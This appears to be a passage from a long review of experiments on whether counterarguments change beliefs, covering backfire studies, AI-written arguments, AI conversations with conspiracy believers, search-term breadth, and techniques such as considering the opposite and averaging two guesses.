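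These experiments were small and had mixed results, but the idea that facts backfire spread widely. Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested it with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues over five experiments. They chose polarized issues, where backfire should be most likely, and found no correction that triggered it. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved factual beliefs on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. How well a correction worked depended somewhat on a person's politics, but corrections usually worked for all three groups.

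Poynter (2016) reported that in an earlier draft of the same research, only the Iraq weapons claim had produced backfire, out of 36 issues tested by then, and that a simpler phrasing changed the result. Nyhan and Reifler's own second experiment had a similar result. The best-known case of backfire therefore seems to depend on the specific question, war and period.

Guess and Coppock tested attitudes as well as factual beliefs. They define backlash as a shift in someone's view away from what the evidence supports, compared with what that person would have thought without it. No experiment can observe this in an individual, because each person either reads the evidence or doesn't. Researchers can only compare group averages. If a group's average shifts away from the evidence, they can conclude that some people backlashed, but they can't rule out backlash among a minority when the average shifts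 toward it.

The capital punishment experiment was one of three. Another surveyed 2,122 Americans on gun control in June 2016, within weeks of a mass shooting in Orlando, Florida. Participants saw graphs, again invented, that linked strict gun laws to either less or more gun violence. Opinions on specific policies hardly changed. But among people who had favoured stricter laws, seeing graphs that linked them to more violence reduced support for such laws by about eight percentage points.

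In the remaining experiment, 1,169 people watched two videos about the minimum wage and then named the hourly rate they would set. Videos against an increase lowered that rate by $1.70 among people who had wanted a high minimum wage. Videos in favour of an increase raised it by 60 cents among people who had wanted a low one, though this result is less certain.

Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates were in the direction of the evidence, and 11 were statistically significant. Guess and Coppock also split their samples by party, ideology, extremity and, for gun control, how important people thought the issue was. The only hint of backlash was among people who considered gun control unimportant, the opposite of what the theory predicts, and it was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

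*Confronting Core Issues* (Velez and Liu, 2024) reviews a 2017 direct replication that did not find the backfire previously reported from correcting a myth about flu vaccines. It also cites a 2020 meta-analysis of fact-checking in which beliefs generally moved towards the correction. Coppock's 2023 book pools many survey experiments and finds that people with very different starting views shift by roughly the same amount. Some studies still report backfire, usually in narrow groups of especially committed people. This could be because only such people are prone to it, or because researchers who look at enough subgroups will find it in one by chance.

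### Arguments aimed at a person's own cause

Defenders of the backfire effect could reasonably reply that researchers had picked the issues in these experiments. A participant might not care about an issue just because it was in the news a lot. Taber and Lodge had already complained that some failed replications used material too bland to provoke a reaction.

Velez and Liu met this objection by asking participants to name an issue they cared deeply about and state their position on it. GPT-3, a language model, then wrote arguments about that position and a scale for measuring it. The participants' answers covered 66 topics. Opinions in the first experiment were strong, with certainty averaging 97 out of 100 before anyone had read an argument.

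The first two experiments, with 1,782 and 1,137 usable participants, used short, mild arguments. People read four for their side, four against it, or two of each, and wrote down their thoughts. Some were told to think about accuracy, and others to think about what each statement meant to them given their existing beliefs. Their responses were thoroughly biased. In the first experiment, 25% disparaged the arguments when all four opposed the participant's position, compared with 9% when all four supported it. Even so, participants' views didn't harden. Most comparisons showed no change, and where there was one, people became slightly less certain.

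For the third experiment, Velez and Liu recruited 2,000 people and had the model write a passionate but civil paragraph against each participant's position. Agreement with that position fell by half a point on a seven-point scale, about a quarter of a standard deviation, relative to agreement among people who read an unrelated text. Agreement fell more among people who knew more about politics, although theories of motivated reasoning predict that they would resist the most.

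In the fourth experiment, with 2,017 people, Velez and Liu instead told the model to write an emotional attack on what the person had said. A participant who supported free public college read that the idea was absurd and that it was time to stop expecting handouts. Because so many people had started at the top of the earlier scales, Velez and Liu also developed two new ones. One asked how willing participants were to defend their position in settings such as a public interview, and the other asked what sacrifices they would make for it. After the attack, willingness to defend the position rose by 0.19 points and willingness to make sacrifices rose by 0.18. The increase in willingness to make sacrifices was about half as large as the gap between the least and the most politically knowledgeable people.

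A fifth experiment tested both tones with 1,922 people. The civil argument lowered willingness to defend the position by 0.22 points, and the hostile one left it about the same. The hostile argument raised willingness to bear costs by 0.20, replicating the fourth experiment, while the civil one raised it by 0.09, which could be due to chance.

This is the best available evidence that counterarguments can harden views, but it is fairly weak. Views hardened in both experiments on only one of the two measures. On that measure, the gap between hostile and civil wording is 0.11 points, which could be due to chance, judging by the standard errors. There is stronger evidence that hostile arguments lack the moderating effect of civil ones. It is also unclear whether this hardening comes from weighing evidence. Velez and Liu suggest that people may simply respond to aggression with aggression.

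A shop owner who is fond of her manager might make a worse decision after reading a letter that calls her a fool for keeping him than if she had received no letter, even if the complaints are the same as in a polite one.

### Conversations with people who believe conspiracy theories

Conspiracy beliefs seem especially hard to change, because believers often distrust official sources and can treat missing evidence as part of the plot. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) cites meta-analyses in which corrections of conspiracy theories and related misinformation have reliable but modest effects, which often shrink or vanish among the most committed believers. But in 2024 the same three researchers found much larger effects when believers talked with an AI system that argued against their particular theory. *Just the Facts* examines the parts of that conversation separately to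 find out why the effects were larger.

Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained what had convinced them. A language model condensed this into one statement, and the participant rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis kept only people who had actually described a conspiracy theory and rated it at 50 or more. The model then replied to their reasons over several turns, and they rated the statement again. The first experiment had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4. The second had 903 and used GPT-5.2.

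| What the researchers did | Fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| Told the AI to inform and not to persuade | 11.6 |
| Told the AI to be brief | 13.8 |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Warned people that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
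| **Second experiment** | |
| Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something else, such as cats and dogs | 1.4 |

Only the ban on evidence and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. Under the ban, the AI still told people that their theory was false, but it used analogies, stories and appeals to emotion instead. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. It built as much rapport as in the standard conversation, so rapport can't explain the difference.

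The single message kept an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect, with an uncertainty range of 58% to slightly over 100%, so the back-and-forth may add something or nothing. The brief version had half as many words and a third fewer claims, and worked at least as well. People seem to need an answer to their own reasons rather than a long list of facts.

For each altered version, the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about half the standard effect or more, so warmth or neutrality may contribute a little. The ban also removed several things at once, including specific facts, sources and reasoning, so the experiment can't show which matters most.

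Costello and colleagues pooled their second experiment with the two from 2024 and found that the drop in belief grew by about two points for each step on a seven-step scale of trust in AI, but was still about 11 points among people with low trust. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Boissin and co-workers, in which beliefs fell by a similar amount when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. Deference to a machine therefore isn't the main explanation. A human with the same facts ready might do about as well, though few people could have them ready for whatever theory a stranger brings up.

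In the 2024 experiments, the effect on belief had not changed substantially two months later. The 2026 experiments measured belief straight after the conversation, so they don't show how long the effect lasts.

The second experiment also asked people beforehand whether they had heard many arguments against their theory and had discussed it with people who disagreed. Their answers didn't predict how much they would change their minds, and the data favour no difference over a difference by about 12 to 1. This counts against the idea that belief in conspiracy theories survives mainly because people never come across the other side, since those who had would have had less left to learn. It also counts against the idea that hearing objections makes people immune to them, since those who had heard them would then have changed their minds less.

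Perhaps the arguments they had met were poor or irrelevant. People who remembered earlier counterarguments as weak did move less, by about 3.5 points per standard deviation, but the statistical support for this is slight. All of this evidence also relies on memory, and someone who reports hearing many objections may have heard the same one many times or stopped listening early. An experiment that gave people weak counterarguments first and good ones later would provide better evidence than their recollections.

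It is unclear how far the findings extend to the most committed believers, because the participants were online volunteers. However, they enrolled without knowing that the study was about conspiracy theories, and few left once they found out. Among people in the first experiment who called the theory very important to how they see the world, belief fell by 8 points in the versions that allowed evidence, a smaller drop than average.

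### Resistance, avoidance and decisions

These experiments suggest that people resist counterarguments less than their remarks about them imply. They disparage the unwelcome study and look for its flaws, but then move somewhat toward its conclusion. This makes avoidance of counterarguments a more plausible explanation for why one-sided beliefs last, but only by elimination. Nyhan and Reifler say they did not study how people search for information, and the other experiments on assigned arguments did not either.

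This design also can't show how large the effect would be if people could choose what to read. Suppose the single message about a conspiracy theory lowers belief by 12 points in everyone who reads it, but only 34 in 100 believers would open it, which is how often people pick the opposing article in a typical laboratory choice between two. Average belief across all 100 would then fall by about 4 points. This assumes that the 34 would react like the rest, but they might be the most open to persuasion, or they might be reading to rebut the message. An experiment that makes everyone read the message can't distinguish these two kinds of reader.

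Changing people's factual beliefs may not change their opinions about what should be done. In the capital punishment experiment, giving opponents two welcome reports instead of two unwelcome ones moved their belief in deterrence by a full point, but their support for the death penalty by only 0.23 points, which could be chance. Presumably many of them opposed it on moral grounds, whether or not it deterred crime. In earlier work reviewed by Nyhan and Reifler, giving people facts about crime, foreign aid or school spending changed their policy preferences, but correcting their inflated estimates of the number of immigrants did little to change their attitudes to immigration.

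A change of opinion may not change a decision, and hardly any study in this literature has measured whether it does. Velez and Liu came closest by asking what sacrifices people would make, but the sacrifices were hypothetical. The conspiracy experiments allow a rough estimate of the effect on decisions. In the second experiment, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9, so the typical participant still thought the theory was probably true. Of those who started above the midpoint, 23% ended below it, compared with 1.5% after the unrelated chat. If people acted on a theory whenever they thought it more likely than not, the conversation would have changed what about one in five of these initial believers did. The figure could be quite different for a riskier action that made sense only at 75% certainty or more, and it can't be calculated from the averages.

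## Experiments that change what selective readers see

Researchers can learn how people react to a counterargument they would normally skip by asking them what they want to read and then randomly assigning what they get.

The answer matters for the conspiracy theory message, which lowers belief by 12 points on average but which only 34 in 100 believers would open. Reading it might lower belief by 20 points among those 34 and by 8 among the other 66, or by only 3 points among the 34 and nearly 17 among the rest. Publishing the message and letting people choose whether to open it would lower average belief by about 7 points in the first case and 1 point in the second. In the second case, nearly all the benefit would depend on getting the message to people who would not choose to open it.

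### Recording a preference before assigning the reading

In what political scientists call a patient preference trial, a name that comes from medicine, participants say which source they would like, do an unrelated task so that the question fades from their minds, and then receive a source at random. Researchers measure beliefs afterwards and calculate the effect separately for each preference group. In a simpler design, researchers randomly split participants into two groups, let one choose its material, and assign material to the other. Knox and colleagues combined the two designs in 2019, so that researchers can also check whether people choose what they said they would.

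Participants might not report their preferences honestly, especially if they think their answer won't affect what they get. *Incorporating Preferences Into Treatment Assignment Problems* (2023) criticises some earlier designs for ignoring this, and proposes trials that give people a reason to tell the truth. But these trials leave some participants with assignments they would gladly swap.

Even when people answer honestly, a problem remains because the lottery randomizes what they read but not what they prefer. If a report has a larger effect on people who wanted it than on people who didn't, the cause might be their interest in it or some other difference between the groups, such as their knowledge or their trust in the source.

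### Vaccine reports in Taiwan

Lin and Tung (2026), in *Self-selection of Information and Belief Update*, used this design in November 2021 with people in Taiwan who were choosing between COVID-19 vaccines. They recruited participants through Facebook advertisements and collected 1,066 complete responses. Most participants had already received one dose, but many still had to decide about a second, and the government had just started allowing people to mix brands.

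Participants estimated how well each of five vaccines worked and how often it caused side effects. They ranked the vaccines by how much they wanted to read about each, then asked for reports on their top three, top two, top one or none. One group received the reports they had asked for. Another received reports on their top three whether or not they had asked for them, and a third received three reports at random. Participants were more likely to receive a report if they asked for it, so they had a reason to answer honestly. The reports gave real trial results.

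Participants mostly asked for reports on vaccines they already knew and thought effective. The average chance of asking for a vaccine's report was 45%, and each step up in a participant's own efficacy ranking was associated with a chance seven percentage points higher.

The main analyses of beliefs include 611 people. Participants generally moved their estimates towards what they read. For every 10 points by which a report exceeded someone's estimate, the estimate rose by about 3 points for efficacy and 6 for protection against hospitalisation. The estimates rose by a further 2.9 and 3.9 points if participants had asked for the report, compared with reports on vaccines outside their top three. Reports on top-three vaccines that people had declined to read had no detectable extra effect.

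Lin and Tung conclude that people update their beliefs more when they have chosen the information, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. The extra movement was upwards, in favour of the vaccine, and not always towards the report. Among people whose report was worse than they had expected, asking for it made no significant difference. When people received reports only on other vaccines, their estimates of efficacy still rose by 5.8 points more for vaccines they had asked about than for low-ranked ones. Some of the apparent effect of choosing a report may therefore be growing enthusiasm for a favourite. This objection is weaker for the hospitalisation figures, where the extra rise without a report was 2.0 points and could be due to chance.

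The unchosen reports were also not strictly counterarguments. A report on Sinovac contains no evidence against Pfizer, and Taiwan had not authorised Sinovac, which gave many participants no practical reason to care about it. A disappointing report on a favourite vaccine is closer to a counterargument, and in that case chosen reports no longer had an advantage.

The effect on decisions was small. A report that people had asked for raised their preference for the vaccine it covered by 2.8 points out of 100, while other reports had no detectable effect. None of the reports clearly changed how many weeks people would wait for a vaccine. Among people who had refused a vaccine outright, a requested report lowered refusals by an estimated 18 percentage points, but this could be chance, because very few people had asked about a vaccine they refused.

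Unlike most belief experiments, this one can check participants' estimates against an outside standard, the reports. Before reading, participants had underestimated efficacy by 13 points and protection against hospitalisation by 25, so the average rise in their estimates moved them towards the evidence.

### What people say they watch and what they watch

Partisan news is a better test of opposition. In 2019, Justin de Benedictis-Kessner and three co-workers used a preference design to argue that partisan media can persuade people with a wide range of media tastes, but they relied on what people said they preferred. *Media Measurement Matters*, a later paper by Chloe Wittenberg and the same four researchers, checked such answers against web browsing. It used a February 2018 survey of 3,513 American adults, nearly all of whom had let a company record the sites they visited.

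Participants said whether they preferred Fox News (conservative), MSNBC (liberal) or the Food Network (entertainment). After some unrelated tasks, half chose a source to read and half received one at random. The partisan articles argued about charter schools and school vouchers, and the entertainment articles gave tips on grocery shopping. Participants then answered 12 questions about education policy. The table compares people who had to read each partisan source with people who had to read the shopping tips.

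| How the researchers sorted people | After Fox News | After MSNBC |
|---|---|---|
| Said they preferred MSNBC | slightly more conservative | no detectable change |
| Said they preferred Fox News | no detectable change | slightly more liberal |
| Mostly visited liberal sites | no detectable change | more liberal |
| Visited moderate or mixed sites | more conservative | slightly more liberal, possibly chance |
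| Mostly visited conservative sites | slightly more conservative | no detectable change |

When the researchers classified people by what they said about their news reading, the other side's articles persuaded them and their own side's did not. The result reversed when the researchers used what people had actually been reading. When they counted only visits to political and other serious news, neither source reliably persuaded people at either extreme.

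The two measures disagree partly because they pick out different people. Only 64% of people with the most conservative browsing said they preferred Fox News, and the sites visited by people who preferred Fox News and people who preferred MSNBC overlapped by almost two thirds. Someone who says they prefer Fox News may still read widely and be open to the other side. Browsing seems the better measure of selective reading, though it misses television and most phone use.

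Chance could also explain much of the disagreement. The groups that had to read a given source averaged about 200 people per preference, and many of the differences between them were not statistically significant. Still, Wittenberg and colleagues found no group that clearly moved further towards its own side in response to an opposing source. People whose browsing included the least news were the most open to persuasion, and they moved towards the side of whichever partisan source they received.

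All of these findings concern two articles on a subject that was not very partisan at the time. Experiments that pay viewers to switch channels test greater exposure outside a survey.

### What people type into a search box

Participants in both of those experiments chose from a short menu. People who use a search engine write their own queries, and the wording can determine which side they hear from before they see any headlines. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) examines this in 21 studies with 9,906 people.

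The researchers first asked 768 people for their views on six topics, including caffeine, nuclear energy and bitcoin, and for the search term they would use to learn more about each. An assistant who didn't know the hypothesis rated which way each term leaned. Most terms were neutral, and the share that leaned either way ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of coronavirus. People's terms tended to lean the way their beliefs did, but only weakly, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.24. The correlation was 0.34 when people picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about.

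Only 8% of the people in that food study said they had worded their search to confirm what they believed, and leaving them out hardly changed the result. This agrees with the experiments on biased advisers, in which people who had no stake in the answer still chose the less useful source. Someone who suspects that coffee is bad for her may type "coffee health risks" simply because she wants to know about the risks.

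Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to search for opposite terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the two groups' beliefs differed in the direction of their search terms on all six topics, by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations. The search results caused this difference, rather than the wording of the terms, because beliefs did not differ when 251 people saw identical results under three different caffeine search terms.

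Answers from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, had a similar effect. Beliefs about petrol prices, crime and nuclear energy differed by about half a standard deviation depending on which way the question leaned, even though the answers briefly acknowledged the other side.

In another experiment, 346 students in the Netherlands searched Google for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, then chose an energy drink to take home. Of those who had searched for benefits, 52% chose the caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those who had searched for risks. This is rare evidence that search results can change a real choice. But both groups made a one-sided search, so the experiment doesn't show that a balanced search would have led to different choices, let alone better ones. There was also no right answer, since a student with an exam the next morning might have had a good reason to take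 the caffeine.

### Attempts to broaden the search

Leung and Urminsky then tried several ways of weakening the effect. Beliefs are on seven-point scales.

| What the researchers changed | People | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gave everyone the search term "caffeine health benefits and risks" | 751 | The slope linking earlier to later belief was 0.55, compared with 0.64 when people used their own terms |
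| Asked for a second search | 130 | The correlation between earlier and later belief was 0.73, compared with 0.58 after one search |
| Asked people before an assigned one-sided search how the opposite search might have changed their beliefs | 431 | The gap between the two sides was 0.87 points, compared with 1.67 when the question came afterwards |
| Secretly mixed broader results into people's own caffeine searches | 193 | Average belief in caffeine's benefits was 4.72, compared with 4.22 |
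| Secretly gave balanced results on ageing and thinking ability | 770 | Average belief was 3.88, compared with 3.28, where higher means a more positive view of ageing |
| Secretly told a chatbot to answer the same question broadly | 793 | Average belief was 3.98, compared with 3.40 |

The experiment in the first row is the most informative because it measured beliefs before and after the search. It found that the broad search helped a little. With a slope of 0.64, two people who start three points apart end up 1.9 points apart on average. With the broad search's slope of 0.55, they end up 1.65 points apart. The direct statistical test put the difference between the slopes at 0.14 (p = 0.029), somewhat larger than the 0.09 these figures give.

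It couldn't have helped much more, because the wording of the search explained little of the persistence. The researchers estimated that wording accounted for 0.045 of the 0.64, or about 7%. The rest may have come from people weighing the results one-sidedly, or from their having good reasons for their views that one page of search results shouldn't overturn.

The second search may have failed because people wrote another query much like the first. But with about 65 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. The prompt worked better, roughly halving the effect of a one-sided search. It made people think about results they hadn't seen, without showing them any.

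The last three rows show that average beliefs shifted, but not that people with opposite views came closer together. People's own searches left them about as negative about caffeine as a search for its risks did, so adding broader results made the average view more favourable. The researchers did not score anyone's answers against the evidence on caffeine, so it is unclear whether the average view also became more accurate. They acknowledge that on topics full of misinformation, a broader search would expose some people to more of it.

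Participants rated the broader results about as useful and relevant as the narrower ones. This is encouraging, because a search engine that balanced its results would fail if people found them irrelevant and left. But participants didn't know the results had changed, and people might object if they found out. When Leung and Urminsky asked 101 people about a "Search Broadly" button, 84% said they would be interested in using it. The browsing data on news are a reason to be cautious about such answers.

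The researchers chose topics where people were likely to be open to persuasion, and they expect weaker effects on strongly held political views. So the results apply better to someone looking up a medicine than to a committed partisan looking up gun control.

### Expert posts and large labels

A website can also recommend the side people are less inclined to pick, while leaving them free to choose what they read. Schweiger, Oeberst and Cress (2014), in *Confirmation Bias in Web-Based Search*, tested two ways of doing this with 174 people, mostly students, on the topic of treating depression. Participants thought psychotherapy was much more effective than medication, but research cited in the paper finds them about equally effective.

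Each participant read two blog posts in which experts praised either psychotherapy or antidepressants. Participants then had at least five minutes to find advice for an imaginary friend with severe depression. They searched by clicking on tags, labels that each led to three posts. The posts covered the two treatments equally, and the researchers had written them to be equally persuasive. The researchers varied the size of the tags. Participants believed that experts had assigned the tags, and that a larger tag meant more experts had used it. Some saw large psychotherapy tags, others large antidepressant tags, and others tags of equal size.

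Overall, people read seven posts about psychotherapy and four about medication. Those who first read experts praising medication then read somewhat less one-sidedly (by 0.30 standard deviations) than those who first read experts praising psychotherapy. The two groups' ratings of the treatments didn't clearly differ (p = 0.09). Since everyone first read one kind of expert post or the other, the experiment can't show whether the opposing posts reduced the bias or the agreeing posts increased it.

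Tag size had a larger effect. With large antidepressant tags, people read equally about both treatments and afterwards rated them about equally effective. The ratings should be interpreted with caution because the researchers counted only treatments that a participant had viewed for at least ten seconds, and the tags affected which treatments those were.

A follow-up, *How Confidence in Prior Attitudes, Social Tag Popularity, and Source Credibility* (Schweiger and Cress, 2019), analysed data from 226 people from a German panel that matched the online population in age and sex. Large antidepressant tags raised the share of treatment clicks that went to antidepressants from about 40% to 51%, but this time had no detectable effect on how effective people thought the treatments were. Participants also found the tags no more credible when a banner attributed them to experienced practitioners instead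 of first-year students. People may have clicked on the large tags because they were easy to see rather than because they took them as expert advice.

In the 2014 experiment, neither the posts nor the tags changed what participants finally recommended to the imaginary friend. Most recommended psychotherapy. Some said that depression comes from a person's life history, and others worried about side effects or addiction. The posts dealt only with effectiveness, so they did not address these reasons.

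This can be reasonable. If two treatments work equally well, it makes sense to choose between them on side effects, so someone who learns that they are equally effective can still sensibly recommend the same one as before. But to change a decision, a counterargument has to address the reasons for it. A shop owner who is renewing her manager's contract because she dreads hiring a replacement will not change her mind on learning that sales would hold up without him.

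### Whether selective reading can improve a decision

If reading the other side improves decisions, people who read one-sidedly should make worse ones. Bouzoukos (2017) argues the opposite in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Decision Quality Through Information Exposure*. According to the thesis, earlier studies found selective reading harmful because they had steered participants into a poor preliminary decision. In one of them, by Kray and Galinsky (2003), groups worked on a case modelled on the 1986 Challenger shuttle disaster. Groups prompted to think about how events might have turned out differently looked for more opposing information and made better decisions.

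Simple arithmetic shows that the objection to steering is sound. Suppose 100 shop owners each make a preliminary choice about whether to renew, then read a counterargument. It persuades 30% of those who chose wrongly, and 10% of those who chose correctly, to switch.

| Owners who start out right | Mistakes corrected | Good choices spoiled | Change in right choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | +30 |
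| 60 | 12 | 6 | +6 |
| 75 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 90 | 3 | 9 | −6 |

An experiment that starts everyone on the wrong option can show a counterargument's benefits but not its harms, because no one has a right choice to give up. Among people who mostly choose well, the same counterargument can do more harm than good. Whether it does depends on how much more often it persuades people who are wrong than people who are right. If it persuaded 30% of those who were wrong and 1% of those who were right, it would improve choices overall as long as fewer than about 97 in 100 people were right at the start.

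Bouzoukos let participants make their own preliminary choices. In the first of six studies, 93 students in Britain, the United States and Greece picked the three most nutritious of six foods. They read short statements about each food, decided which ones to read in full, and then chose again. Nutritionists had ranked the foods, so the study could measure whether the choices improved. Improvement correlated at 0.38 with how far the "supportive" statements a student read outnumbered the "contradictive" ones. The thesis reports positive correlations in the other five studies too.

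These correlations don't show that selective reading improved anyone's decision. Students chose how much to read from each side, so a third factor, such as knowing more about nutrition, could have affected both their reading and their choices. The study also measured quality as the change between the two choices, so a student who kept the same three foods scored zero. If one-sided readers mostly kept their choices while some balanced readers switched to worse ones, the correlation would be positive even though selective reading hadn't improved any decisions.

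It is also somewhat unclear what the first study counted as selective reading. Its statements supported or contradicted the nutritional value of each food, including the three that the student had just rejected. Praise for a rejected food is a counterargument to the student's choice. If the study counted that praise as supportive, some of the students who scored highest for selective reading were the most willing to read counterarguments.

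A fairer test would let students make a first choice, randomly assign half of them to one-sided reading and half to balanced reading, and compare both groups' final choices with the nutritionists' ranking. Researchers should also report results separately for students whose first choice was good and those whose first choice was bad, since, by the arithmetic, balanced reading should mainly help those who started with a bad choice.

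## Experiments that ask people to argue against themselves

In the experiments so far, someone else had to work out the counterargument and get it to the person who held the view. An easier method is to ask people why their own view might be wrong, which psychologists call considering the opposite. This can't give them new facts, but it might remind them of facts they have overlooked. If the shop owner who has read only good sales figures is asked for reasons to doubt her manager, she may remember that two of her best assistants left in the spring.

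### Being fair and considering the opposite

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested the method in two experiments. One examined biased assimilation, which Lord and Lepper had already found in the capital punishment study. The other examined how people check an impression of someone's personality. For example, a person who suspects that a new colleague is outgoing might ask her only about parties she has enjoyed, and nearly anyone's answers would seem to confirm the suspicion.

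In each experiment, the researchers prompted people to consider the opposite, either by telling them to do it or by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. They compared both methods with an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In both experiments, considering the opposite corrected the bias more than the instruction to be fair did.

The instruction to be fair gave a stronger hint about what the researchers wanted, so it should have worked at least as well if people had only been trying to please them.

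Telling people to be fair probably failed because most people, like the shoppers who called their searches balanced, think they already are, so the instruction gives them nothing new to do. Considering the opposite is a more specific task. When a study supports their view, they can ask whether they would think as highly of its method if it had found the reverse.

### Confidence in answers

The 1984 experiments measured bias, not accuracy. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had asked questions with known answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. People chose one of two answers and estimated the probability that they were right.

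In the first experiment, 68 people answered ten questions normally. For ten more, they first wrote every reason they could think of for and against each answer. In the second experiment, about 200 people chose an answer and then wrote one reason supporting it, one reason contradicting it, or one of each. The table compares their answers with and without written reasons. Overconfidence is average stated confidence minus the percentage of answers that were right. The calibration score is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

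| What people wrote | Right answers | Overconfidence (points) | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against both answers | 62.9% → 66.9% | 9.1 → 2.8 | 0.022 → 0.005 |
| One supporting reason | 62.4% → 62.2% | 9.8 → 9.4 | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| One contradicting reason | 63.8% → 65.3% | 7.4 → 5.2 | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One reason of each kind | 64.5% → 64.6% | 6.7 → 5.7 | 0.012 → 0.006 |

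Writing a supporting reason changed almost nothing, presumably because people think of supporting reasons anyway. This helps explain why asking people to try harder doesn't work. Koriat and colleagues argue that extra effort does little good unless people direct it towards reasons against their answer.

They also conclude that a contradicting reason helps only when people write it on its own, but their figures are less clear. The calibration score fell by 0.006 both for people who wrote one contradicting reason and for people who wrote one reason of each kind, though only the first drop was statistically significant. Writing both may well still help less than writing only a contradicting reason. People who wrote both often gave a contradicting reason that only qualified the supporting one, and another group of 44, who wrote a reason for each answer before choosing, showed no improvement.

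None of the increases in right answers was statistically significant. Considering the opposite made people more realistic about their answers but did not clearly improve the answers themselves. This is useful to someone who can respond to doubt by looking the answer up or making a smaller bet, but not to someone who has to pick one answer and move on.

Many people also found the task hard. The researchers had to drop 11 of the 66 people asked to write contradicting reasons because they had written only or mostly supporting ones.

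### Price estimates

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested the method at German garages and car dealers. They were studying anchoring, in which a number people have just considered pulls their estimate towards it. In earlier research they review, neither prizes for accuracy nor explicit warnings about the direction of the effect reduced it.

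An experimenter drove a ten-year-old Opel with a small dent to 60 mechanics and dealers, one at a time, and asked whether it was worth repairing. He mentioned to some that he thought the car should sell for 2,800 marks, and to others that it should sell for 5,000. Half the experts then estimated its value. The other half first heard that a friend of his considered the figure too high (or too low), and had to give reasons against it.

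| Figure the experimenter mentioned | Average estimate without counterarguments | Average estimate with counterarguments |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 marks | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 marks | 2,520 | 2,783 |
| Gap between the two | 1,043 | 347 |

The counterarguments removed two thirds of the gap. However, the experts had some help coming up with them, because the friend's remark was an opposing opinion. Some of the effect could come from hearing that somebody disagreed.

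It is also unclear how much accuracy improved, even though the two groups' estimates moved closer together. An independent expert had valued the car at 3,300 marks if sold to a dealer and 4,500 if bought from one. Counterarguments brought both groups' average estimates closer to 3,300. If the midpoint of 3,900 is the standard instead, the high group's average moved further away by more than the low group's moved closer. The experimenter had asked only for the "approximate price", so either standard is defensible.

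A second experiment by Mussweiler and colleagues shows why. They asked 31 students for the probability that Chancellor Kohl would win the next German election, and that Oskar Lafontaine would be the opposition's candidate, after mentioning either 20% or 80% as a figure picked at random. Some students listed three arguments for the event and others listed three against it. Estimates moved in the direction of the arguments whichever figure the students had heard. Students who heard 80% and argued against the event gave lower estimates, relative to the average for each question, than those who heard 20% and argued for it. The arguments had therefore more than cancelled out the figure's effect, though with about ten students in each group, the overshoot could be chance.

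Arguing against a number therefore seems to push an estimate in one direction, even when the estimate is already right. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge that someone who wrongly suspects a bias can make an accurate judgement less accurate. Like a counterargument from someone else, the method helps most where people are usually wrong in a known direction.

### Averaging two opposed guesses

Averaging the first judgement with the second can limit the damage from overshooting. Herzog and Hertwig (2009) call this dialectical bootstrapping in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*.

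Suppose 100 customers visited a shop yesterday, and the owner guesses 110. When asked to assume that she is wrong, she remembers that it rained all afternoon and guesses 80. Her first guess is off by 10 and her second by 20, but their average, 95, is off by only 5 because the errors are on opposite sides of the truth and partly cancel. If she had remembered a busy morning and guessed 120, the average would be 115, which is off by 15, and she would have done better to keep her first guess.

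More generally, let the first guess be too high by e, and let the second miss by d, where d is positive if it is too high and negative if it is too low. The average misses by (e + d)/2. This is a smaller miss than e whenever

−3e < d < e

In the example, any second guess between 70 and 110 helps. It can be almost three times as wrong as the first guess and still help, if it is wrong in the other direction.

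Herzog and Hertwig asked 101 students in Basel to date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity, and later to date them again. Half just gave a second estimate. The others had to assume that their first estimate was off, think of reasons why, decide whether it was more likely too high or too low, and estimate again. Averaging the two estimates reduced the error by 4.1% in the group that argued against itself and by 0.3% in the group that just guessed again. Rewards in the group that argued against itself depended on the better of the two estimates, which might have encouraged bolder second guesses. But in a later group with the same incentive and no special instructions, averaging reduced the error by only 0.7%.

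White and Antonakis (2013), in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, reanalysed the same data and found no difference between the groups. People who just guessed again repeated their first answer 20% of the time, compared with under 1% among people told to argue against it. Averaging two identical answers gives a change of zero. Herzog and Hertwig had scored each person by the median change over the 40 questions. With so many zeros, that median was zero for 29 of the 51 people who just guessed again, even if some of their other answers had improved a lot. White and Antonakis instead compared each person's median error before and after averaging. It fell by 5.1 years in both groups, from about 131 years to about 126.

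In their reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping* (2013), Herzog and Hertwig accept that the advantage depends on the measure. They defend their own measure by arguing that people really are reluctant to change their answers and that a measure of accuracy should reflect this. But this reluctance matters for a decision only if it leaves people with larger errors, and on White and Antonakis's measure it didn't. The experiment gives good reason to average two guesses, but no firm reason to argue against oneself between them.

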